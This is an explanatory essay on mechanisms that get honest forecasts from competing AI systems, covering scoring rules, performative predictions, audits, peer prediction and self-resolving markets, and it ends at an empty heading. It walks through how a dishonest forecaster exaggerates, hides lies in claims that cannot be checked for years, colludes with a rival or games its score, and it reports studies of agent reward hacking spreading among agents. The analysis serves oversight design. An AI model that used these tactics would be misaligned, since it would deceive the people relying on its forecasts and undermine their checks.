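The theorem also assumes that the systems care only about their scores. In the earlier case, where both know that the chances are 0.5 and 0.25, suppose Firm 2 pays A a commission. If the judge counts the most favourable forecast, A must report just over 0.5 for Firm 2 to get it hired, which lowers A's score by about 6.25 on average. If the judge averages the forecasts, A can report 0 for Firm 1 and 0.26 for Firm 2. When B is honest, the averages are then 0.25 for Firm 1 and 0.255 for Firm 2, so the judge hires Firm 2 and A loses only 0.01. If B anticipated this, it could raise its own forecast for Firm 1 to 0.52, which would get Firm 1 hired and gain B about 25. Unless the rival is that alert, a judge who suspects outside interests is safer counting the most favourable forecast.

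The zero-sum score also fails here when both systems have the same owner. If that owner prefers Firm 2, both systems can report 0.2 for Firm 1 without lowering either one's score.

### Forecasts that change the outcome by being published

The judge may not be the only person who reacts to a forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI publishes a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

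*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, are self-fulfilling because publishing any one of them makes it correct. These forecasts are called fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues treat them as the standard of honesty, because if the AI published any other number, it would no longer believe its own forecast.

A proper score doesn't lead the AI to any of the forecasts that remain accurate once published. Under the Brier score, publishing a 10 per cent chance of a bank run brings an expected penalty of 0.09. Publishing 100 per cent makes a run 94.6 per cent likely and brings an expected penalty of only 0.054, the lowest available. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore publish 100 per cent and very probably cause a run.

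Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on how forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. The possible error shrinks as the forecast's influence shrinks. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scores that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the judge likes, but they prove this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs simple scores that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no events, using a model that includes audits.

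Even an honest fixed point may lead to a bad outcome, as the 90 per cent forecast does for the bank. Sometimes no fixed point exists. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. Their risk is 90 per cent without the care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast above 70 per cent is therefore too high, because the patient gets the extra care, and a forecast of 70 per cent or less is too low, because the patient doesn't. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which leaves the patient without the extra care.

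Asking for conditional forecasts gives the question a correct answer again, which is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. But a single AI then has the same incentive as in the law-firm example. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds the extra care, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16.

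### Conditional and causal probabilities

Even an honest conditional forecast may not predict the effect of the judge's decision. Companies don't choose their lawyers at random, so the chance of filing among companies that hire Firm 1 can differ from the chance of filing if the judge hires Firm 1.

Suppose 60 of 180 similar companies have their accounts in order. Whichever firm they hire, those companies file 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. Companies with their accounts in order tend to prefer Firm 1.

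| | Accounts in order | Accounts not in order | Filings | Share that file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired Firm 1 | 50 | 10 | 42 | 70% |
| Hired Firm 2 | 10 | 110 | 30 | 25% |
| All companies | 60 | 120 | 72 | 40% |

If A says 0.7 for Firm 1 and B says 0.4, both may be right, because A is giving the share of Firm 1's clients that file, while B is giving the share of all companies that would file if every company had to hire Firm 1. The judge needs B's kind of number, which reflects the causal effect of the choice. On that measure, the two firms are equally good.

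A proper score rewards forecasts like A's, because the judge can score forecasts about Firm 1 only on companies that hired it. On those companies, B's forecast of 0.4 receives an extra penalty of 0.09 on average. Training on past cases would therefore teach a system to predict outcomes for companies that hired the firm, which is the wrong question.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. A judge can come close to meeting this assumption by choosing only on the basis of the forecasts, or at random. If it also relies on private knowledge, such as the state of its own accounts, the systems will treat its choice of firm as evidence of that knowledge. With two systems, one can also learn from the choice what the other knows. If the judge would hire Firm 1 only because of a high forecast from A, B should take A's evidence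 into account when it states the chance of filing if Firm 1 is hired.

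## When the outcome is years away

The share-filing dispute ends on 15 March, but many important forecasts take much longer to resolve. Suppose the same company is developing a drug, and the judge is considering an investment that pays off only if the drug is on sale within ten years. Call that event X. A gives it a probability of 0.40 and B gives it 0.05.

### Sealing the reports and paying later

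The judge can still use a proper score and pay it once the outcome is known. Each system sends its forecast to a third party, who keeps both sealed so that neither system can copy or undercut the other. The judge deposits the money, and ten years later the third party opens the forecasts, finds out whether the drug is on sale and pays each system its own score minus its rival's. The delay reduces the value of every possible payment by the same factor, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected value.

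However, a less valuable payment does less to discourage an AI with outside interests from exaggerating. In an earlier example, A gained 20 for each unit by which it raised the judge's number, and it exaggerated by 0.10 when the judge paid 100 times the Brier score. If A discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, 100 in ten years is worth 61 today, and the exaggeration grows to 0.16. The judge can offset this by investing the deposit and paying out the returns.

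Investing the deposit doesn't help if the system is retired before it can collect. If A has a 20 per cent chance of being retired each year, it has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Together with the discounting, this cuts the value of the 100 to 6.6. A then does best to report a probability of 1 whatever it believes, and the judge would have to pay about 15 times as much to get the exaggeration back down to 0.10.

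Forecasting systems can disappear quickly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to test a system that other researchers had published earlier that year, but they couldn't reproduce it because Google had withdrawn parts of the news service it used. Similarly, a score that arrives in ten years comes too late to train the model that made the forecast. The judge could pay the developer instead, but would then need to know what else the developer stands to gain.

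Honest reporting also stops being the best strategy if the event itself changes the chance of payment. Suppose A believes the probability of X is 0.40 but is half as likely to be paid if X happens as if it doesn't. Its best report under the Brier score is then (0.40 × 0.5)/(0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60) = 0.25. If X is human extinction, nobody could collect a payment after it happened, so the best report is always 0.

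Even if deferred payment makes both systems honest, the judge still doesn't know which one to believe and has to invest or decline this year. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Three years later, only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Another group of questions resolves in 2030. *Improving judgments of existential risk* favours a method that avoids the wait by asking top forecasters to predict one another's judgements.

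### Finding an earlier question

The judge can look for a question that resolves soon and that the systems disagree about for the same reasons they disagree about X. For example, the company will finish a small trial of the drug next year. Let C be the event that the trial succeeds. If the trial fails, the company could still change the dose and try again.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial succeeds, P(C) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
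| Chance of X if it succeeds, P(X given C) | 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Chance of X if it fails, P(X given not C) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Overall chance of X | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The last row follows from the others. For A, it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1.

If the trial succeeds, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 5, because A gave success a probability of 0.5 and B gave it 0.1. If it fails, they shift towards B by a factor of 1.8. A judge who began with no preference and weighted the two forecasts by these odds would put the chance of X at 0.64 after a success and 0.05 after a failure. A decision that looked impossible this year might be easy next year, if the investment can wait. The calculation assumes that the system with the better forecast of the trial also has the better forecast of what follows, which is reasonable only if each system's two forecasts come from the same understanding of the drug.

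The systems themselves don't have to end up agreeing. Their forecasts for X are now 0.35 apart. A failed trial would narrow that gap to 0.08, but a successful one would widen it slightly, to 0.38.

The judge needs a way to choose among many candidate questions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) calculate how far apart two forecasters expect to be after a question resolves. Because the forecasters also disagree about how the question will resolve, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. For the trial, A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, which gives a geometric mean of 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.155, so the trial should close 56 per cent of the present gap.

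### Moving the disagreement into the late claims

A dishonest system can prevent the early question from counting against it. Suppose A privately agrees with B about everything but wants the judge to invest. It can report 0.1 for the trial, as B does, and lie only in its conditional claims. If it keeps 0.7 for the chance of X after a success, it needs to claim 0.367 after a failure, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.367 = 0.40.

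The judge now can't learn from the trial which system to trust, because the two systems assigned the same probability to each result. The gap will still average 0.35 after the trial. Nobody can score A's false claims for ten years, and by then A may no longer exist.

Scoring the trial forecast with a Brier score doesn't stop this. It would stop a system that believed 0.5 from copying B's 0.1, since with the Brier score multiplied by 100, that misreport would lose it 16 points on average. But here A believes 0.1, so its trial forecast is honest and incurs no such loss. Sealing the reports doesn't help either, because A can report its own belief without seeing B's number.

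The judge can ask A to explain why a drug that fails its first trial should still have better than a one-in-three chance of reaching the market. If only a few per cent of earlier drugs recovered from such a failure, A will have to say what makes this one different. The judge can also ask for more questions that will be settled early, such as whether the company will start a second trial within a year of the first one failing. But A can match B's answers to these too, and if it matches B on everything that will happen in the first nine years, no evidence from those years can show which of them is right.

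A better defence is to ask about something that must happen before X can. Suppose regulators will not approve the drug without a large final-stage trial, which would have to begin within six years. A can't give X a probability of 0.40 without giving the trial a probability of at least 0.40. If B gives the trial 0.10, A can't copy that number without contradicting its own forecast for X. If the trial begins on time, the odds shift at least 4 to 1 towards A. If it doesn't, they shift at least 1.5 to 1 towards B, and X is ruled out.

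This brings the test forward from ten years to six, which is still too late for a decision this year. It also works only if X has a necessary step that the judge can observe, and a stock market crash, for example, may not have one.

### How well early questions settle human disputes

Rosenberg and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to find such questions for a real dispute. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

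The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online and in about 35 moderated calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for early questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four.

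The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI.

The question that promised to bring the most pairs of opponents together was about dangerous capabilities. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

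| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe after such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |

Their forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. Weighting the two possible gaps as in the drug trial gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who mainly use a logarithmic measure, report 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5 per cent. The best question that 22 motivated people could find was far less favourable than the constructed drug example, where the reduction was 56 per cent.

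An outside judge could learn more from this question than the participants' own plans to update suggest. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic gave it 1 per cent. If it happened, the judge's odds would shift by a factor of 25 towards the concerned group, yet the median sceptic would raise their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to 1 per cent. If it didn't happen, the judge's odds would shift by a factor of only 1.3 towards the sceptics.

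Much of the dispute was about claims that no event before 2030 could test. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 per cent, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups agreed on the intermediate step and disagreed about what comes after it, which is the position a dishonest A would want, and they didn't need to copy each other's early forecasts to reach it.

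Some questions would even push the groups apart. If several respected alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in the earlier 2022 tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations seem a little more flexible. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that they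 or their opponents had updated their views, 24 per cent reported no updating and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Some of the tournament's early questions have since favoured the domain experts. They gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to AI progress on three benchmarks and to an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the olympiad, the experts gave 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the evidence is much weaker than that because all four results reflect the same general progress in AI.

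Even so, this doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. A judge may therefore learn very little about the accuracy of a system's forecast for 2100 from its record on questions that resolve quickly.

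Better questions may help. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about AI-caused extinction by 2100. They asked each person for plausible events that would greatly change their forecast, then for further events that would matter if those happened, forming a tree. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how each result would change their forecasts.

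Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025). A question was more informative if forecasters expected its result to change their minds more, allowing for how likely each result was. The best question from the interviews, which resolves in 2050, provided 6.3 per cent of the information that knowing the final answer would, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best popular question.

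These figures describe how eight people expected to update, and people may not update as they expect. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as questions resolve in 2030. They also found the method very laborious and suggested using language models for some of the work. With AI disputants, the judge could easily ask both systems for hundreds of candidate questions and all three probabilities on each.

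### Checking answers against each other

A judge who can't wait for any outcome can still check whether a system's forecasts are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The judge asks related questions in separate sessions, so the system can't adjust one answer to fit another. Its answers for X and not X should add up to 1. Its answer for "C and X" should equal its answer for C multiplied by its answer for "X given C".

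If the answers break these rules, someone can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them at the system's own prices. Suppose A assigns a probability of 0.40 to X and, in another session, 0.70 to not X. A trader can sell A both bets for 1.10 in total and pay out exactly 1 whether or not X happens.

The same method works for conditional claims. Suppose A says 0.5 for C and 0.7 for X given C, but only 0.25 for "C and X", which should be 0.35. The trader makes three bets, one of which is cancelled if the trial fails:

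| Trader's bet | C and X | C but not X | Not C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "C and X" at 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sell "X given C" at 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Sell 0.7 of a bet on C at 0.50 | −0.35 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Paleka and colleagues use this sure profit to measure incoherence. In their version, the trader bets against a market maker of Hanson's type whose opening prices are the system's forecasts, and the measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the system gives an event *p* and its opposite *r*, the profit is

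−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

If two forecasts should total 1 but are 0.5 and 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, which is the threshold used for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the total by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057 because the same error matters more near 0 and 1.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to several language models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. Models with more coherent conditional forecasts were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Checking an event against its opposite was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. They caution that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models do better at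 both tasks. A judge can already use the 3,000 checks they published on questions that resolve by 2028.

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.22. When they split the possibilities into three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the typical error was about 0.47. So a judge may learn more by asking about every possible outcome for the drug than by asking only whether it will be on sale.

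In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence as the largest sure profit a bettor could make from a model's forecasts about stock returns. Irrelevant details in the question could increase incoherence tenfold. It also grew as the logical links between events became more complex, which may be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already correctly handle simple structures, such as mutually exclusive or nested events. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models and that persistent incoherence on a question was a sign of error.

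The judge can also check whether a system's forecasts are coherent over time. A system that expects to raise its forecast tomorrow should raise it today, so its current forecast shouldn't predict the direction of its next change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' confidence at the start of their reasoning with their confidence at the end. Models tended to become more confident in whichever answer they initially leaned towards. This pattern was widespread, and stronger versions of it were associated with worse Brier scores.

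*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses another test, which compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty falls. The trial should move A's forecast from 0.40 to either 0.7 or 0.1, a squared change of 0.09 either way. Uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), should fall by the same amount, from 0.24 to an average of 0.15. If a system's forecasts move more than its uncertainty falls over many questions, the system is reacting to noise.

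### Why coherence doesn't establish accuracy

Coherence can't settle the dispute about the drug, because A's 0.40 and B's 0.05 are both coherent. The dishonest version of A that copies B's forecast for the trial is coherent too. The laws of probability restrict how forecasts fit together but allow almost any forecast for a single event. A system that answers 0.5 to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, and one that never changes its forecast passes both checks on forecasts over time.

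Making a system more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to remove opportunities for sure profit. The forecaster became more coherent on the checks they corrected for, but it didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues explain why with an example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, since anyone who wins by five also wins by one. The smallest correction changes both to 45 per cent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong.

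In their tests, the smallest correction removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts without special training also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse. Training a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and removed 82 to 90 per cent of the incoherence, depending on the measure. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7 per cent. When two of A's answers conflict, the judge should therefore look at the reasons A gave for each before deciding which to change.

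The checks force a system that lies about one probability to lie about others too. Suppose A claims 0.40 for X but agrees with B that the first trial has a 0.1 chance of success. To be consistent, A must give at least 0.30 to "the first trial fails and the drug still reaches the market" and at least 0.40 to the large final-stage trial beginning on time. A careless system may contradict one of these when the judge asks about it in a separate session. A capable one can avoid contradictions by calculating all its answers from a single invented set of probabilities, but its inflated forecast for the final-stage trial will still count against it in six years if that trial never begins.

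## When no outcome will ever be observed

Some disputes never produce an outcome that the judge can use to score the systems' probabilities, however long it waits. Waiting won't show whether a large program contains a flaw that lets an intruder in, but the judge can pay for an expensive investigation that might. Nobody can ever observe whether a company that missed its deadline with one law firm would have met it with another, so there the judge can only compare the systems' answers with each other.

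### Investigating a few disputes at random

Suppose A and B disagree about 100 programs. For each one, A says there is a 0.7 chance of a flaw and B says 0.4. A full investigation costs 5,000 per program, or 500,000 for all of them. The judge can instead collect all the reports, then pick five programs at random, investigate those, and reward each system with its score minus its rival's on those five. This costs 25,000.

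The random draw, like a delay, reduces every expected payment by the same factor, so honest forecasts still have the highest expected payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of forecasts about whether ten scientific studies will replicate. The judge can reward honest forecasts on all ten as long as somebody might repeat at least one of them.

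However, the smaller expected payment again does less to deter a system with an outside interest. In the earlier example, where A's stake in the judge's number was λ = 20 and the judge paid *b* = 100 times the Brier score, A exaggerated by 0.10. If the judge investigates a fraction *a* of disputes, A's best report becomes

*q* = *p* + λ/(2*ab*), up to a maximum of 1.

With an audit rate of 5 per cent and the old payment, A would report 1 whatever it believed. To bring the exaggeration back to 0.10, the judge has to keep *ab* at 100, so the payment must grow in proportion to 1/*a*.

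| Share investigated | Multiple of the Brier score | A pays B if there is no flaw | Cost of investigating, per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 33 | 500,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 165 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 660 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3,300 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 33,000 | 500 |

The average payment per dispute is the same in every row, but the rare payments become very large. A fine deters a system only if the judge can collect it. If a system can lose at most 10,000 on one claim, the judge must investigate at least 1 per cent of disputes to keep the exaggeration to 0.10, and at least 10 per cent to keep it to 0.01.

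The judge also has to draw the sample after the reports are in. If A can tell that some programs are too large for anyone to investigate, it can misreport on those without penalty. An investigation that sometimes errs does less harm. If it reaches the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time in either direction, a system that believes 0.7 does best to report 0.66, and a judge who knows the error rate can convert that back to 0.7.

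Audits also build up a record, but slowly. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, the judge would need about 320 disputes to collect the 16 or so outcomes that together favour one system by 20 to 1.

None of this works when the audit rate is zero, because no payment can make up for a zero chance of being checked. Suppose the judge hired Firm 1, a law firm, the company missed its filing deadline, and the judge wants to know whether to seek compensation. A says the company would have had a 0.7 chance of filing on time with Firm 2, and B says 0.4, but no investigation can show what would have happened with Firm 2.

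### Why rewarding agreement fails

The simplest substitute for the truth is the other system's answer. Lehmann traces the idea to a 2004 computer game in which two players see the same picture, type labels for it and score when their labels match. The game produced cheap labels for training AI, but it discouraged players from using knowledge the other player lacked. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", since the other player probably won't know the species.

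A and B face the same problem. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.5 that the company would have filed with Firm 2, and each examines a different part of Firm 2's past work. Each system has a one in three chance of a favourable finding, which raises its probability to 0.7. An unfavourable finding lowers it to 0.4. A finding is therefore favourable 46.7 per cent of the time if the company would have filed with Firm 2, and 20 per cent of the time if it wouldn't have. Suppose also that the two systems' findings are independent given the true answer.

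If A's finding is favourable, the chance that B's is too is 0.7 × 0.467 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.387. B will therefore probably report 0.4 whatever A has found, so a system that earns money only by matching should also report 0.4. Both then report 0.4 every time, and their perfect agreement gives the judge no information. Paying for closeness instead of exact matches doesn't fix this. If B is honest and the judge penalises the squared distance between the reports, A's best report after a favourable finding is its average guess at B's number, 0.516, rather than its own probability of 0.7.

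### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, keep the comparison but change what the judge scores. In their method, called peer prediction, the judge treats A's report as a forecast of B's. If A reports a favourable finding, the judge enters 0.387 on A's behalf as the probability that B will report one too. If A reports an unfavourable finding, the judge enters 0.307 as the probability that B will report a favourable one. The judge then applies a proper scoring rule to that probability, with B's actual report as the outcome. After a favourable finding, 0.387 is the right forecast, so A does best by reporting honestly even though B will probably disagree.

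A's incentive to tell the truth is weak. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.7 moves the forecast by only 0.08, which costs A an average of 0.64 when the judge pays 100 times the Brier score. The same lie would cost A 9 if the judge could observe the truth. Without observing it, the judge would have to pay 14 times as much to deter the lie equally well.

To calculate 0.387 and 0.307, the judge must also know the starting probability and how often each finding occurs, which a weak judge rarely does. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require this knowledge. It asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so an answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively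 predicted. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

If a large number of systems had findings like A's and B's and reported them honestly, the results would be:

| | Would have filed | Would not have filed |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting a favourable finding | 47% | 20% |
| Average prediction of that share | 34% | 32% |
| Score for answering "favourable" | +0.31 | −0.47 |
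| Score for answering "unfavourable" | −0.21 | +0.17 |

A system with a favourable finding thinks the first column is 70 per cent likely. It expects to score 0.08 by reporting its finding honestly and −0.09 by lying. A system with an unfavourable finding expects 0.02 from honesty and −0.16 from lying. Although "favourable" is the minority answer in both columns, an honest system has no reason to switch to the majority answer.

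"Favourable" is more common than predicted only if the company would have filed, so the judge can get the right answer by comparing the actual and predicted percentages. A vote would not show this difference. Lehmann reports that the comparison beat majority voting in the original tests, but that several later studies found little or no advantage over simpler ways of combining answers.

With only A and B, the share saying "favourable" can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which is far too coarse for the original truth serum. Later versions work with two or three respondents. But neither peer prediction nor the truth serum prevents A and B from colluding. If both always report an unfavourable finding, their average Brier penalty under peer prediction falls from 0.221 to 0.094. Each gains about twenty times what a system loses by lying while the other is honest.

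People do find such deals. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon settled on false reports that paid better than honest ones. Workers on a fixed wage were more honest. But the game made a fixed wage look better than it would be for forecasters, because telling the truth took no effort. A forecaster on a fixed wage has no reason to do research.

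### A market that settles on its own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a longer chain of forecasters. The systems report probabilities one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the judge closes the market with a fixed probability α. The final report, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome in Hanson's payment rule. A system that moved the price from *s* to *q* earns

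*b* [*r* ln(*q*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*))].

This is *b* times the reduction in cross-entropy, where cross-entropy is the average log penalty a forecast would receive if *r* were the true probability. With *b* at 100, a system that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 16.7 if the final report is 0.8 and loses 17.2 if it is 0.4.

The last *k* systems get a flat fee instead, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. If the judge wants to score about 20 systems and *k* is 10, it sets α at 1/30. Each system then has a 29 per cent chance of getting the flat fee.

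The final reporter has seen everyone's reports and has evidence of its own. If A is honest and the others believe it, A expects the final report to equal A's own probability on average. The reward is highest for a system that reports what it expects the final report to be, so A should report what it believes.

The flat fee is there because A can mislead whoever reports next. Suppose a market has only A and B, and B reports last. A has an unfavourable finding and believes the probability is 0.4. If A reports 0.4, it expects to earn 2.0. If it reports 0.7, it expects to earn 6.6, because B concludes that A's finding was favourable, adds its own and reports either 0.84 or 0.61. This market rewards A for lying, and A's 0.7 in the dispute could be the same lie.

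Later reports gradually weaken A's influence. In this example, A no longer gains by lying once five more systems, each with its own findings, report after it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general result that the most A can distort its expectation of the final report is multiplied by 1 − δ with each later system. Here δ measures how much the evidence depends on the true answer, from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for conclusive evidence. In the example δ is only 0.04, and their formula has to cover every case, so it gives a *k* of about 66. If each finding pointed the right way 80 per cent of the time, the formula would give 6.

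With *k* large enough, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a system that expects all the others to be honest loses money on average by lying. The proof assumes that:

- all the systems are rational and indifferent to risk, share a common prior, and know this about each other;
- each possible finding leads to a different probability, so that others can work out the finding from the report;
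- the findings are independent given the truth;
- every system has at least a minimum amount of evidence, and none has overwhelming evidence.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If every system expects the others to repeat the same number, its best response is to repeat it too. The market then pays nothing to any scored system after the first, so systems that keep their own winnings would earn more on average if all were honest. This gives less protection if the systems share their winnings or have the same owner, because then only their total matters. If they all report 1 in a market that opened at 0.5, the first system earns 69.3, the most the market can ever pay in total.

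### Too few systems, with too much in common

A and B can't be the only participants in this market, because both would be among the last *k* and collect the flat fee. The judge could recruit other models or run many copies of A and B, but extra reports help only if they add independent evidence.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even those from different companies. A judge who chooses the best available models is therefore choosing those with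 the most similar errors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions that had since resolved. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both say 0.5 therefore have identical errors whatever happens, even if neither has made a mistake. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

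A shared mistake can do more damage in the market than in a simple average. Suppose ten systems all read the same misleading article about Firm 2, and each treats it as a favourable finding of its own. Each multiplies the odds by 7/3, and together they push the price from 0.5 to 0.9998, although one such finding would justify only 0.7. The market also pays them for this. If the second system knows the article is false and moves the price from 0.7 back to 0.5, it loses about 34 when the other eight push the price up again.

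Systems that see each other's reports may copy bad behaviour too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where a way of fooling the grader spread in 27 minutes among 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures.

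Vaid's agents were writing code, not forecasting, and one of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat, so the results may not carry over to the market. Still, the market's honest equilibrium depends on each system expecting the others to be honest, and seeing a misreport that looks profitable gives a system reason to doubt that they will be. Warnings from honest agents may help. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

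The judge could hide the reports by running two separate markets and settling each on the other's final price. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this design but prefer the single market. With two markets, each price contains only half of the information, and systems have some reason to move their reports closer to the common prior because they don't know what information has reached the other market.

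### Tests on people and language models

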